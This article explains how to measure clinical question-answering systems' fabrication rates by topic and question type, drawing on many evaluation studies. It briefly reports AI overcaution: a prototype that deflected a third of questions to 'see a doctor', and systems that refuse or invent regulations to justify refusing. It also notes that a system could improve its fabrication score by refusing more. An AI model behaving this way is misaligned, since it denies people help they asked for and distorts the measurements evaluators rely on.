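# Measuring where a clinical question-answering model fabricates: hallucination rates by topic and question type

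## What is a hallucination map of a clinical question-answering system?

A hallucination map is a table of estimated fabrication rates for one version of one question-answering system, broken down by medical topic and question type, with the uncertainty of each rate. A fabrication is content that an answer presents as fact but that has no basis in the evidence chosen for checking it, such as an invented study, a dose that no drug label gives, or a recommendation absent from the guideline. The table is useful because a system's average rate can hide large differences between topics and question types. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) used 2,075 constructed mental health questions and found hallucinations (a broader category than fabrications) in 6.5% of all answers, but in 10.9% of answers on medication.

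### Language models and deployed systems

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers set its internal numbers by training it on a large amount of writing, then train it further to give useful answers. The basic procedure contains no step that looks up a fact. The model writes about a rare drug interaction by the same process as it writes about aspirin, and the two sentences read equally well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain the resulting falsehoods as ordinary statistical error, because a model that cannot tell true statements from similar false ones will produce some of the false ones. They add that the usual tests perpetuate the problem by giving more marks for guessing than for admitting uncertainty.

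Clinical question answering is the use of such models to answer questions about health and medical care. Some users are clinicians who ask questions while treating patients. OpenEvidence, a platform for clinicians in the United States, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that, in the same study, treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' queries and diagnosis for 13.9%, and about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics. Three of the study's co-authors are OpenEvidence employees.

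Patients and their families also ask clinical questions, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, more than 40 million people bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT each day. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can often check a chatbot's claims against what they already know, but patients may lack the expertise to do this with medical advice. A surgeon with a question about kidney disease is better able to catch an error than a patient, but may still miss one because the question is outside their specialty.

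Both groups use a deployed system rather than a language model alone. The system combines a model version, instructions, settings, and usually some form of retrieval. The instructions are fixed text that developers place before every user's question. Retrieval finds documents relevant to the question and adds passages from them to the model's input, so the answer can draw on a current guideline as well as on what the model learned in training.

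Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, describes one such system, a research prototype for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on a phone. A small program turns the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The phone compares that list with the stored lists for 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and selects the three closest passages. These are added to the prompt with the question, and a language model writes an answer that cites them. Ren tested exactly this configuration, down to the version number of the document bundle. Such precision is sensible because changing only the instructions cut the share of questions that the model deflected with advice to see a doctor from about a third to roughly 3%. Ren also withdrew a bilingual version of the instructions, reasoning that safety-critical instructions should not be released in a language in which nobody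 had evaluated them.

Other studies support this. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) compared five prompt styles on five small models and found that asking the model to play a role lowered accuracy in every model and on every dataset. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, ranging from no supporting documents to several kinds of retrieval. It measured the rate of high-risk errors, meaning wrong choices that could plausibly lead to clinical harm. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in that rate, and model family accounted for 8%.

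The first of those figures probably overstates the role of deployment. One of the six conditions supplied an explanation written by a clinician who already knew the correct answer, which no working system can do, and it cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. Standard retrieval cut them only to 9.6%. Multi-step retrieval was more accurate than standard retrieval (78.1% against 76.0%) but had a slightly higher rate of high-risk errors, at 10.3%. Even these smaller differences are large enough that a fabrication rate for "the model" is not well defined until the rest of the system is specified. Retrieval also doesn't eliminate fabrication. In Ren's tests the retrieved passages did not improve the small model's answers on average, and Kim and colleagues found that search reduced hallucinations but left a rate they call non-trivial.

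A deployed system also changes over time, so a map covers only one version of it. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, lists the platform's continuous updating as one reason findings from one date may not carry over to another.

### Topics, question types and cells

Each question gets two labels, a topic and a question type. The topic is its medical subject, such as cardiology or medication in depression. The question type is the kind of information the user wants, such as a dose, a cause or a management plan. "What is the starting dose of this anticoagulant in atrial fibrillation?" and "What causes atrial fibrillation?" have the same topic but different types. A cell is one combination of topic and type, for instance dose questions in cardiology, and a full map has a hallucination rate for every cell.

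The map's labels depend on who is asking the questions. For ChatGPT users in four countries of the Global South, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses categories such as general health education and questions about symptoms or test results. Physicians' questions need different categories. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) automatically grouped 620 real questions to OpenEvidence from 30 specialties into eleven themes, with therapeutics and toxicity the most common. Crossing the specialties with the themes would give 330 cells with an average of fewer than two questions each, so anyone who builds a map has to merge cells or collect far more questions. Published tables by topic often have too few items in each cell. For example, the neurocritical care table in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations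 Generated by Large Language Models* divides 300 citations among three models and at least eight topics, so each percentage is based on about a dozen citations at most.

### Two meanings of frequency

"How often does the system fabricate about dermatology?" can refer to the proportion of dermatology answers that contain a fabrication, which is the topic's fabrication rate, or to the number of such answers the system gives in a week. The weekly number also depends on how many dermatology questions arrive, so calculating it requires the traffic share, which is the proportion of all questions that fall in a given topic or cell.

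A hypothetical system covers only two topics. Topic A accounts for 90% of the questions and has a fabrication rate of 2%. Topic B accounts for the other 10% and has a rate of 15%.

| Topic | Traffic share | Fabrication rate | Fabricated answers per 100 questions to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 1.8 |
| B | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Whole system | 100% | 3.3% | 3.3 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The overall rate is the sum of those products, 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 15% = 3.3%. In general, the overall rate is the sum of *w* × *r* over all cells, where *w* is a cell's traffic share and *r* is its fabrication rate. The plain average of 2% and 15% is 8.5%, more than twice as high, and would be correct only if users asked about A and B equally often. A test set with the same number of questions on every topic produces this plain average unless someone reweights the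 results by traffic share.

The system fabricates answers more than seven times as often on topic B as on topic A, but A still produces more fabricated answers in total because it receives far more questions. If B's share of questions rose above about 12%, B would produce more. The overall fabrication rate also depends on each topic's share. If B grew from 10% to 20% of questions, the overall rate would rise from 3.3% to 4.6%, even if the rate for each topic stayed the same.

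Which of the two numbers to use depends on the decision. A physician who reads one answer on topic B needs the rate, because the overall figure of 3.3% badly understates her risk. A developer also needs the rate to choose where to attach a warning or refuse to answer. Refusing all B questions would prevent 1.5 fabricated answers for every 100 questions the system receives and lose 8.5 sound ones, whereas refusing all A questions would prevent 1.8 and lose 88.2. Anyone looking for fabricated answers to study also needs the rate, since 100 answers on B will contain about 15 and 100 answers on A about two.

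Counts matter when the concern is the total number of fabricated answers. A hospital whose staff ask this system 10,000 questions a month should expect about 330 fabricated answers, 180 of them on A, the topic that looks safe. A developer who can make only one repair should look at the count too. Halving the rate in A removes 0.9 fabricated answers per 100 questions and halving it in B removes 0.75, so repairing A does slightly more good if both repairs take the same effort. They may not, since going from 2% to 1% could well be harder than going from 15% to 7.5%. Neither rates nor counts include severity, and an invented reference in one topic may matter much less than an invented dose in another.

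Real data also show that the overall hallucination rate depends on what users ask. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 answers from everyday conversations with 25 general-purpose models and found hallucinations in 31.4% of them, but in 60% of those on mathematics and on dates. A tutoring service built on those models would have a much higher overall rate because its users would ask more about mathematics.

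### The steps of building a map

The work has an order, and most of the later steps depend on decisions made in the earlier ones.

1. Define what counts as a fabrication, since published definitions of hallucination vary, and name the reference standard, which is the evidence (a guideline, a drug label, a bibliographic database) against which reviewers will judge each claim.
2. Sort the system's questions into topics and question types by written rules, and record the traffic share of each cell.
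3. Draw a representative sample, with known probabilities of selection, from the questions that the system receives.
4. Put the sampled questions to the deployed system, with its version, instructions, retrieval and settings held fixed, and store the answers.
5. Flag the answers likely to contain a fabrication with a detector, which is an automatic method and often a second language model.
6. Have qualified people review the flagged answers, along with a random portion of the unflagged ones.
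7. Correct the rate in each cell for the mistakes of the detector and of the reviewers.
8. Publish the rates beside the traffic shares, with a range of uncertainty for every cell.

Automatic flagging, the fifth step, costs less than having reviewers check answers, but the sixth step is still needed because many flags can be wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic verifier flagged 606 instances in answers about European cardiology guidelines. An audit confirmed 284 of them as true hallucinations and attributed 235 to verifier errors and 87 to differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. A map built on the raw flags would have shown more than twice as many hallucinations as the audit confirmed. The sixth step also includes unflagged answers because an audit of flags alone cannot reveal what the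 verifier missed.

### How a map differs from a leaderboard score

A leaderboard ranks systems by one number on a shared set of test questions. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% in September 2026 on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing examinations. A perfect score leaves no errors to sort by topic, and the multiple-choice format gives little room for the errors that a hallucination map records. The examination supplies possible answers with each question, whereas a system answering a physician has to write out the drug, the dose and the supporting study itself.

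Scoring by accuracy alone also treats a wrong answer and an "I don't know" as the same failure, an objection Kalai and colleagues raise. Suppose one system answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and gets ten wrong with full confidence, while another answers 88 correctly and declines the other twelve. The first ranks higher on accuracy, but on a hallucination map it would have higher hallucination rates wherever its ten errors were fabrications.

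Some rankings use real questions and human experts, which removes part of the difficulty. In the evaluation by Feng and colleagues, physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had written each answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21.1. These margins don't give a fabrication rate because the judgements are relative, and an answer can win when both contain an invented dose or when neither does. Length also had an influence, since every system had more wins than losses on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

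Even within a single specialty, error rates on some questions can be far from the average. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, the mean rate of high-risk error without supporting documents was 12.0%, but between 52.9% and 97.1% of the 34 models made such an error on each of the 15 worst questions. A ranking may be enough for a hospital choosing between two products, but a hospital that has already bought one needs to know where these errors occur so it can decide which answers a pharmacist should check before anyone acts on them.

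## What counts as a fabrication, and how is its rate defined?

The definition of a hallucination can change the measured rate more than the choice of model does. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models the same 100 orthodontic questions. The best and worst models differed by 27 percentage points in the share of answers with any hallucination. Counting only content that could alter a treatment decision cut the overall rate from 89.8% to 13.0%.

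Hallucination has no standard definition. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes published definitions as varied and sometimes contradictory. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

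### Six kinds of content that studies count

Five of the kinds in this table are faults. Unsupported but true content may be good advice, though many studies count it as hallucination.

| Kind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The reference standard has nothing that corresponds to the content | A detailed account of a treatment protocol that does not exist |
| Factual error | The standard covers the point and differs from the answer | A cut-off of 175 beats per minute for episodes of fast atrial rhythm, where the guideline has 170 |
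| Outdated advice | An earlier edition supports the content, but the current one does not | Starting daily aspirin in a healthy 70-year-old to prevent a first heart attack |
| Faulty reasoning | The facts are right, but the conclusion does not follow | Results from severe, treatment-resistant depression taken as proof that a drug works in depression generally |
| Unsupported but true | The content is correct, but the chosen standard does not contain it | A correct force for moving a tooth, given without a source |
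| Omission | The answer leaves out something clinically necessary | Advice on stopping sertraline, an antidepressant, with no mention of tapering the dose |

The heart-rhythm cut-off is a real error reported in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. The depression example is modelled on one in *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), which sorts clinical errors into 13 types.

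*HAD* (2025), a general taxonomy of hallucinations, distinguishes fabrication from factual error by whether established knowledge directly refutes the content. A children's dose for a drug whose label lists none is a fabrication, while a dose of 50 mg where the label lists 5 mg is a factual error, because a reviewer can correct it from one line of the label. The wrong dose may well be the more dangerous of the two, so a map should show the factual error rate beside the fabrication rate.

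Many published hallucination rates consist mostly of factual errors. The cardiology audit confirmed 59 distinct false claims and labelled them all true hallucinations. Of these, 25 gave a wrong number, 14 misstated the strength or direction of a recommendation, eight gave the wrong class or level of evidence, and six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients. Only the remaining six, which cited a part of the guideline for content it does not contain, are clearly fabrications.

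Fabrications are also harder to prove. A reviewer can disprove a wrong threshold by citing the right one, but has no comparable source to show that a trial never took place. The review form in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) therefore has a separate option for fabrications, in which the reviewer gives the most relevant source available and describes the search that failed to find the content.

Omissions need to be counted separately from fabrications because a shorter answer has less room for fabrication but is more likely to leave something out. Farrow and colleagues include omission among their types of hallucination. If a total combines the two, one could rise as the other falls without changing the total.

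### Faithful but wrong, right but unsupported

An answer from a system with retrieval can fail in two separate ways: it can depart from the retrieved passages (a failure of faithfulness) or be untrue (a failure of factuality).

Suppose a hospital's document library still holds a withdrawn protocol for a blood thinner. The system retrieves the protocol, summarises it accurately and cites it. The answer is faithful to its source, but the dose is wrong. A reviewer will accept the answer if they check it against the retrieved passage, but not if they check it against the current drug label. *Trust, truth and transparency* points out that a model's outputs are only as reliable as the data behind them.

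Now suppose the library is current, but the retrieved passage gives only the usual adult dose. The model adds from its training that patients with poor kidney function need less. If that is true of the drug, the addition is correct and possibly important, but the passage does not support it. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) uses a single yes-or-no label for both content absent from the input and medically false content, so the two hypothetical answers would get the same label for opposite reasons.

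In the cardiology audit, 50 of the flagged claims were correct according to an outside source and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline.

The measured rate also depends on how strictly reviewers interpret "supported". In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check clinical notes written from 100 consultation transcripts. When the checker rejected everything the transcript did not state outright, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. For instance, it rejected "lisinopril" because the patient used the brand name Zestril. A second version, which accepted synonyms and reasonable clinical inference and also drew on a medical knowledge base, gave a rate of 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. The checker and the annotators may still have rejected different claims, and the researchers work for Augnito, a company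 with an interest in clinical documentation. The study also concerns notes, where inference from the conversation is part of the job. Even so, changing the checking method moved the rate by 26 points, which is too much to ignore when measuring hallucination in question answering.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. It cites an earlier evaluation, SourceCheckup, in which valid links did not guarantee that the sources supported the answers, even when the models used retrieval. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, recorded cases where the link led to a different source from the one cited, but that source contained the information. Whether such a citation counts as fabricated depends on which of the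 three questions the reviewer asks.

### Answers, claims and citations

A rate also needs a denominator, which can be answers or claims. Suppose a system gives ten answers of 20 claims each, and one answer contains four false claims. One of the ten answers contains a false claim, so the answer rate is 10%. Four of the 200 claims are false, so the claim rate is 2%. If the four false claims were in four different answers, the answer rate would be 40% and the claim rate would still be 2%.

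The per-answer fabrication rate also rises with answer length. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, about 10% of five-claim answers and about 33% of 20-claim answers will contain at least one false claim. A system that writes longer answers can therefore have a higher per-answer rate even if its individual claims are just as accurate.

Citations are a third possible unit. In the orthodontic audit, Llama 3.3 70B gave 10.8 citations per answer, and the databases had no record of 48.9% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0 per answer, with 15.8% untraceable. Llama's citations were about three times as likely to be untraceable, but it produced roughly eleven times as many untraceable citations per answer. Under the same citation rule, 100% of Llama's answers and 50% of Claude's contained at least one hallucination, a factor of two.

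The cardiology study checked answers with four retrieval methods in each of three runs, so it could count the same false claim up to twelve times. Its 284 confirmed hallucinations contained 59 distinct claims, spread over 39 of the 160 questions.

The best main measure for a hallucination map is the fabrication rate per answer, because traffic shares count questions and each question gets one answer. Reporting the rate per claim as well shows whether a high per-answer rate comes from frequent fabrication or from long answers.

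### A rate measured against one paragraph

*Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) uses a very narrow reference standard, a single textbook paragraph for each question. A program took paragraphs from public-domain medical textbooks, discarded very short or uninformative ones, and gave the rest to LLaMA-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model wrote one question and its answer from each paragraph, in a format such as true/false, a list or a short answer.

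Medically trained annotators then read each pair beside its paragraph, with separate flags available for factual errors and more obvious hallucinations. About 45% of the pairs went to a second annotator who could not see the first one's verdict, and two adjudicators settled conflicts. Of 5,543 answers, 1,090 met the study's definition of hallucination, a rate of 19.7% (95% confidence interval 18.6 to 20.7).

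The interval is narrow because the study included many answers. It does not account for uncertainty about the definition or about how well the task represents clinical use. The model was given the source paragraph and wrote its own questions, so the study measured how often it made errors when turning a text into test material. Answering a clinician's question in a deployed system is a different task, and the rate there could be higher or lower.

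Annotators also rated each question-answer pair's relevance to general practice from 1 to 5, and 98.8% of pairs scored 5. The study reports this as the share of responses with the maximum rating for plausibility, and concludes that the output almost always seems plausible to a non-expert. The rating is weak support for that conclusion, because a question about tuberculosis drugs can be highly relevant to a general practitioner and still have a plainly wrong answer.

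Checking support against one paragraph doesn't account for true statements found elsewhere, even on the next page of the same book. It also doesn't test whether the paragraph is still correct. Many public-domain textbooks are old, so an answer could repeat obsolete advice and pass. The study's written definition also covers more than lack of support, since it includes irrelevant output and output that ignores the instructions. The 19.7% therefore can't serve as a fabrication rate.

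In a second experiment, eight models answered questions from this set. When asked to list the contraindications to metformin, a diabetes drug, six left out true contraindications or added unsupported ones. Before trying to fix such an error, a developer would need to know whether the model had omitted a contraindication or added one, which may be a fabrication.

### Severity and the orthodontic audit

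Allaf and Ozcan put part of their reference standard beyond dispute by including something that does not exist, such as a bracket system, a measurement index or a reference, in 45 of their 100 questions. The invented thing was the subject of the question in 20 of these and a detail in an otherwise realistic clinical question in the other 25. Any substantial description a model gives of the invented thing is unsupported, because no correct description exists.

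Each category of hallucination was assigned to a severity tier based on how a clinician might act on it. Invented protocols, superseded clinical claims and wrong numbers went into the clinical tier because they could change treatment. Invented devices went into the operational tier because they could waste time and money. Untraceable citations and misattributed discoveries went into the epistemic tier because they make an answer harder to verify without changing its recommendation. Of the 500 answers, 13.0% had content in the clinical tier, 19.6% in the operational tier and 84.0% in the epistemic tier, with some answers in more than one.

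Each model answered all 100 items. The broad rule in the table counts any citation that the checking program did not verify, including those where the database request failed. The strict rule counts only citations for which a completed search found nothing.

| Model | Any hallucination, broad rule | Any hallucination, strict rule | Clinical tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
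| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

Allaf and Ozcan's figures show prevalence and severity ranking the models in nearly the same order, although they conclude that the rankings differ. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 change places between the broad rule and the clinical tier, but they were only one point apart under the broad rule. The strict rule gives the same order as severity. The gap between the models changes more, shrinking from 27 points to six. After correction for multiple comparisons, no pair differed reliably in the clinical tier, though the audit had only a 56% chance of detecting a six-point difference.

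The 13.0% also depends heavily on the trick questions, which contain an invented element. Clinical-tier content appeared in 26.7% of answers to these questions and 1.8% of answers to the others. The coding rules explain part of this gap, because an answer could count as containing an invented protocol only if the question had an invented element. The 1.8% would therefore exclude any protocol that a model invented unprompted.

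Under the same rules, the clinical-tier rate among items with an invented element was 70% for questions on skull measurement and biomechanics and 0% for questions on cases and landmark studies. Most of the invented elements in the first group were protocols, concepts or equations, which count as clinical under the severity scheme, while those in the second were citations, people or trials, which do not. The difference between these topics therefore partly reflects how the scheme classifies invented elements.

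No clinician outside the research team rated the severity of individual answers, and the result depends on where the boundary is drawn. Adding invented devices to the clinical tier raises its rate from 13.0% to 24.8%. Reviewers could instead judge each case by its consequences. Farrow and colleagues treat an error as clinically significant if it would change diagnosis or management, although their paired reviewers disagreed on almost a third of the examples. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions on patient cases, also bases its scores on how the answer uses the invention. An invented blood result that affects the diagnosis earns zero for factual accuracy, and the reasoning score is capped if the reasoning relies on it. Judging case by case takes more expert time, but it can distinguish an invented reference behind sound advice from one that justifies a dangerous dose.

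### The seven-category medical taxonomy

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a taxonomy for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. It uses "hallucination" very broadly. The right-hand column below compares its categories with the six kinds described earlier.

| Category | What the checker looks for | Corresponding kind |
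|---|---|---|
| False or outdated medical facts | Medical statements that are wrong or superseded | Factual error, outdated advice, some fabrications |
| Faulty citations | Invented, incorrect, irrelevant or ambiguous references | Fabrication or factual error |
| Faulty reasoning | Contradictions and invalid steps | Faulty reasoning |
| Mishandled context | Details of the user's prompt that the answer omits, distorts or invents | Omission, factual error or fabrication |
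| Unsafe recommendations | Harmful advice, including wrong doses | Any kind, since this category describes a consequence |
| Ignored instructions | Failure to do what the user asked | None |
| Other inaccuracies | Remaining errors, such as conflating gender with biological sex | Mostly factual error |

The taxonomy helps a team decide what to repair, since an invalid inference and an invented reference need different remedies. It does not yield a fabrication rate directly, because fabrications are spread across several categories, each of which also contains other faults. A team that wants the rate has to add a separate label for fabrications.

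### A definition that reviewers can apply

In a hallucination map, a claim counts as a fabrication if it is specific and checkable, the answer presents it as fact, and a documented search of the reference standard finds neither support for it nor a corresponding entry. Reviewers can apply this definition in six steps.

1. Before reading any answers, name the reference standard, with editions and dates. It should have a main source, such as the current guideline, and back-up sources, such as drug labels and a bibliographic database.
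2. Divide each answer into single claims. Leave out details repeated accurately from the question and general remarks with nothing to check. Keep any invented patient details, and anything the answer adds about a non-existent thing named in the question.
3. Look for each claim in the main source and then in the back-ups. Accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and inferences that a competent clinician would draw.
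4. Label a claim a factual error if the standard contradicts it, or outdated if an earlier edition supports it. Label it unsupported but true if only a back-up source confirms it, and a fabrication if no source has anything that corresponds to it. If a database was unavailable, label the claim "not assessed". Record faulty reasoning separately where the facts are right but the conclusion does not follow.
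5. Count an answer as fabricated if it contains at least one fabrication, and divide by all the answers in the cell. Report the claim rate as well.
6. Count omissions against a list of necessary content written in advance, and grade each fabrication by whether acting on it would change diagnosis or treatment.

A plain refusal makes no medical claim, so it counts as an answer without a fabrication and stays in the denominator. If the system answers part of a question, or invents a regulation to justify refusing, reviewers score the claims it makes. The refusal rate has to appear beside the fabrication rate, because otherwise a system could improve its score by refusing more. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, refuses 40 and fabricates in six of the 60 it tries to answer. Its fabrication rate is 6% of all questions but 10% of attempted questions. The first figure helps a hospital estimate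 how many fabrications its staff will see, and the second describes the risk to a clinician reading an attempted answer.

Hedged answers need a stricter rule than many studies use. Words such as "may" and "typically", or a closing reminder to consult a professional, do not change a claim's label. "Some evidence suggests that this protocol shortens treatment" is still a fabrication if the protocol does not exist, because the reader will believe that it does. An answer is exempt if it rejects the false premise or makes clear that it cannot confirm the particular study, drug or protocol. In the orthodontic audit, ignoring hedges altogether would have raised the clinical-tier rate only from 13.0% to 14.4%, but the increase could be much larger for a system that hedges more. Reviewers should record hedging in a separate column. Allaf and Ozcan defined an invented protocol partly by the absence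 of hedging, so they could not use those cases to test whether hedged answers were any safer.

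## Do fabrication rates differ by topic and question type?

Most studies that compare topics or question types find that hallucination rates differ, sometimes by a factor of four or more. The evidence for these differences is weaker than it appears, because the studies tend to use few questions per topic, constructed or deliberately difficult questions, or a measure much broader than fabrication. The best-supported difference is between mental health topics in one model, Llama 3.3. It's unclear whether the topics cause that difference or whether the questions on some topics are harder.

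### Ten topics in mental health

In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni and colleagues built each question from four elements: the user's background, the topic, the situation and the emotional tone. They drew the values from prepared lists, and OpenAI's GPT-4o turned each combination into one first-person question. About 29% of the situations came from online support forums, and the team wrote the rest. An automatic filter and then human experts removed implausible combinations, such as a retired teenager.

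Three annotators labelled every answer Llama 3.3 gave, and senior medical informatics experts settled disagreements. Incorrect clinical statements and invented medical resources both counted as hallucinations, so the rates below combine factual errors with fabrications.

| Topic | Questions | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 174 | 19 (10.9%) | 23 (13.2%) |
| Finding professional care | 155 | 15 (9.7%) | 16 (10.3%) |
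| Anxiety | 300 | 25 (8.3%) | 42 (14.0%) |
| Clinical depression | 348 | 26 (7.5%) | 65 (18.7%) |
| Social life and relationships | 179 | 13 (7.3%) | 13 (7.3%) |
| Treatment approaches | 272 | 18 (6.6%) | 25 (9.2%) |
| Crisis and suicidality | 163 | 7 (4.3%) | 59 (36.2%) |
| Specific comorbidities | 189 | 5 (2.6%) | 7 (3.7%) |
| Identity and self-perception | 184 | 4 (2.2%) | 16 (8.7%) |
| Administrative and legal concerns | 98 | 0 (0.0%) | 6 (6.1%) |

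The table's rows add up to 2,062 questions, 13 short of the study's total of 2,075, but the gap is too small to matter. If all ten topics had the same true hallucination rate, chance would produce a table this uneven less than one time in a thousand (chi-squared is about 29 on nine degrees of freedom).

The exact order of the topics is much less certain. The gap between medication and anxiety, for example, could easily be chance. The contrast is clearer between the six topics with the highest rates, which had 116 hallucinations in 1,428 answers (8.1%), and the three with the lowest, which had nine in 471 (1.9%).

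Several of these topics are closer to question types. "Finding professional care" describes what the user wants to know, whatever their disorder, and "medication" covers many questions about facts such as doses and side effects. The table therefore can't show whether medication's high rate is due to the subject or the kind of answer required.

Questions about crisis and suicidality had a below-average hallucination rate but by far the highest omission rate, at 36.2%. Ni and colleagues suggest that distressed messages lead the model to give broad, sympathetic replies without specific guidance. Such a reply may leave out a crisis line even if it contains nothing false, so measuring only fabrications would make these questions look fairly safe.

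### Topic or wording?

Ni and colleagues also tested whether topic still mattered when the other elements were similar. They estimated each question's hallucination risk from three of the four elements, then paired each question that had produced a hallucination with one of similar estimated risk that had not. They then compared the matched questions on the fourth element.

When they compared topics this way, no topic was significantly more or less common among the failures. When they compared situations, the failures were harder to read (US grade level 12.7, against 10.1) and longer (21.9 words, against 17.1). The researchers conclude that how a user frames a question affects the risk more than its topic does.

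The result for wording is fairly convincing within this set of questions, but the result for topic is weak. The researchers compared situations using 76 pairs but don't report how many pairs they used to compare topics. If they also used 76, the test would probably have missed even the differences in the table. Medication accounts for about 14% of the questions with hallucinations and 8% of the others, or about 11 questions and six in 76 pairs. That gap would not be statistically significant in the paired test the researchers used, and neither would the gap for any of the three lowest topics. Length and reading level are easier to test because every pair contributes a measurement, whereas few pairs include any one topic.

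The matched comparison also serves a different purpose from a hallucination map. Suppose medication questions fail more often only because the people who ask them write longer and more complicated messages. Someone reading an answer about medication would still face the higher risk, so the map should show the higher rate. A developer trying to reduce that rate would want to know that the length and complexity of the messages were responsible.

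The unadjusted rates are limited too, because the researchers chose which situations to combine with each topic, and real medication questions may be longer or shorter than theirs. The rates also come from a single, older model.

### Invented citations on three disorders

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, measured fabrication more directly. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders, chosen because they differ in public familiarity and research coverage. Major depression is the best known and most studied, binge eating disorder comes next, and body dysmorphic disorder (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) has the least coverage.

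For each disorder, GPT-4o wrote a general review and a specialised review of digital treatments. The researchers searched for every citation in Google Scholar and several other databases, and then in the journal itself. They counted a citation as fabricated only if they found no publication that closely matched its title and authors.

| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Both reviews |
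|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The difference between disorders is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the test treats all 176 citations as independent. They came from only six texts, and errors within one text may well be correlated. Each combination of disorder and review type has a single text, so the study can't separate the effect of the disorder from ordinary variation between texts. The two binge eating reviews differ by 29 percentage points, more than the gap between any two disorders.

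The instructions may also have encouraged fabrication. Each prompt asked for at least 20 citations, preferably from the last ten years, whereas clinicians' questions rarely set a minimum. According to Linardon and colleagues, researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. A careful writer could reach 20 by citing background papers, but a model told to supply that many may invent some.

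Real citations also contained errors, such as a wrong year or volume number. According to the article's table, 41 of 64 real citations on depression (64%) were fully accurate, compared with 26 of 43 on binge eating (60%) and 10 of 34 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%). The abstract gives the last figure as 20 of 34, but only 10 fits the study's overall total of 77 accurate citations. Real citations on body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three, contained errors much more often, although these too came from only two texts.

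Studies that compare broader subjects don't always find different fabrication rates. Linardon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5, now outdated, fabricated a similar share of its citations in the natural sciences (27.3%) and the humanities (23.4%).

### Fields prone to misinformation

*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller and colleagues, *BMJ Open*, April 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok. The researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025, so the results describe models that are now well out of date. They asked each chatbot ten questions apiece on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the 250 answers, judging 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

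An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without professional guidance. The ratings also reflected completeness and false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. Many problematic answers may therefore contain no fabrication.

The abstract gives each field an average z-score, which measures how far its results lie from what an even spread of problematic answers would produce. Negative scores are better. Vaccines (−2.57) and cancer (−2.12) did best, and stem cells (+1.25), athletic performance (+3.74) and nutrition (+4.35) did worst. The scores rank the fields but don't give the percentage of problematic answers in each.

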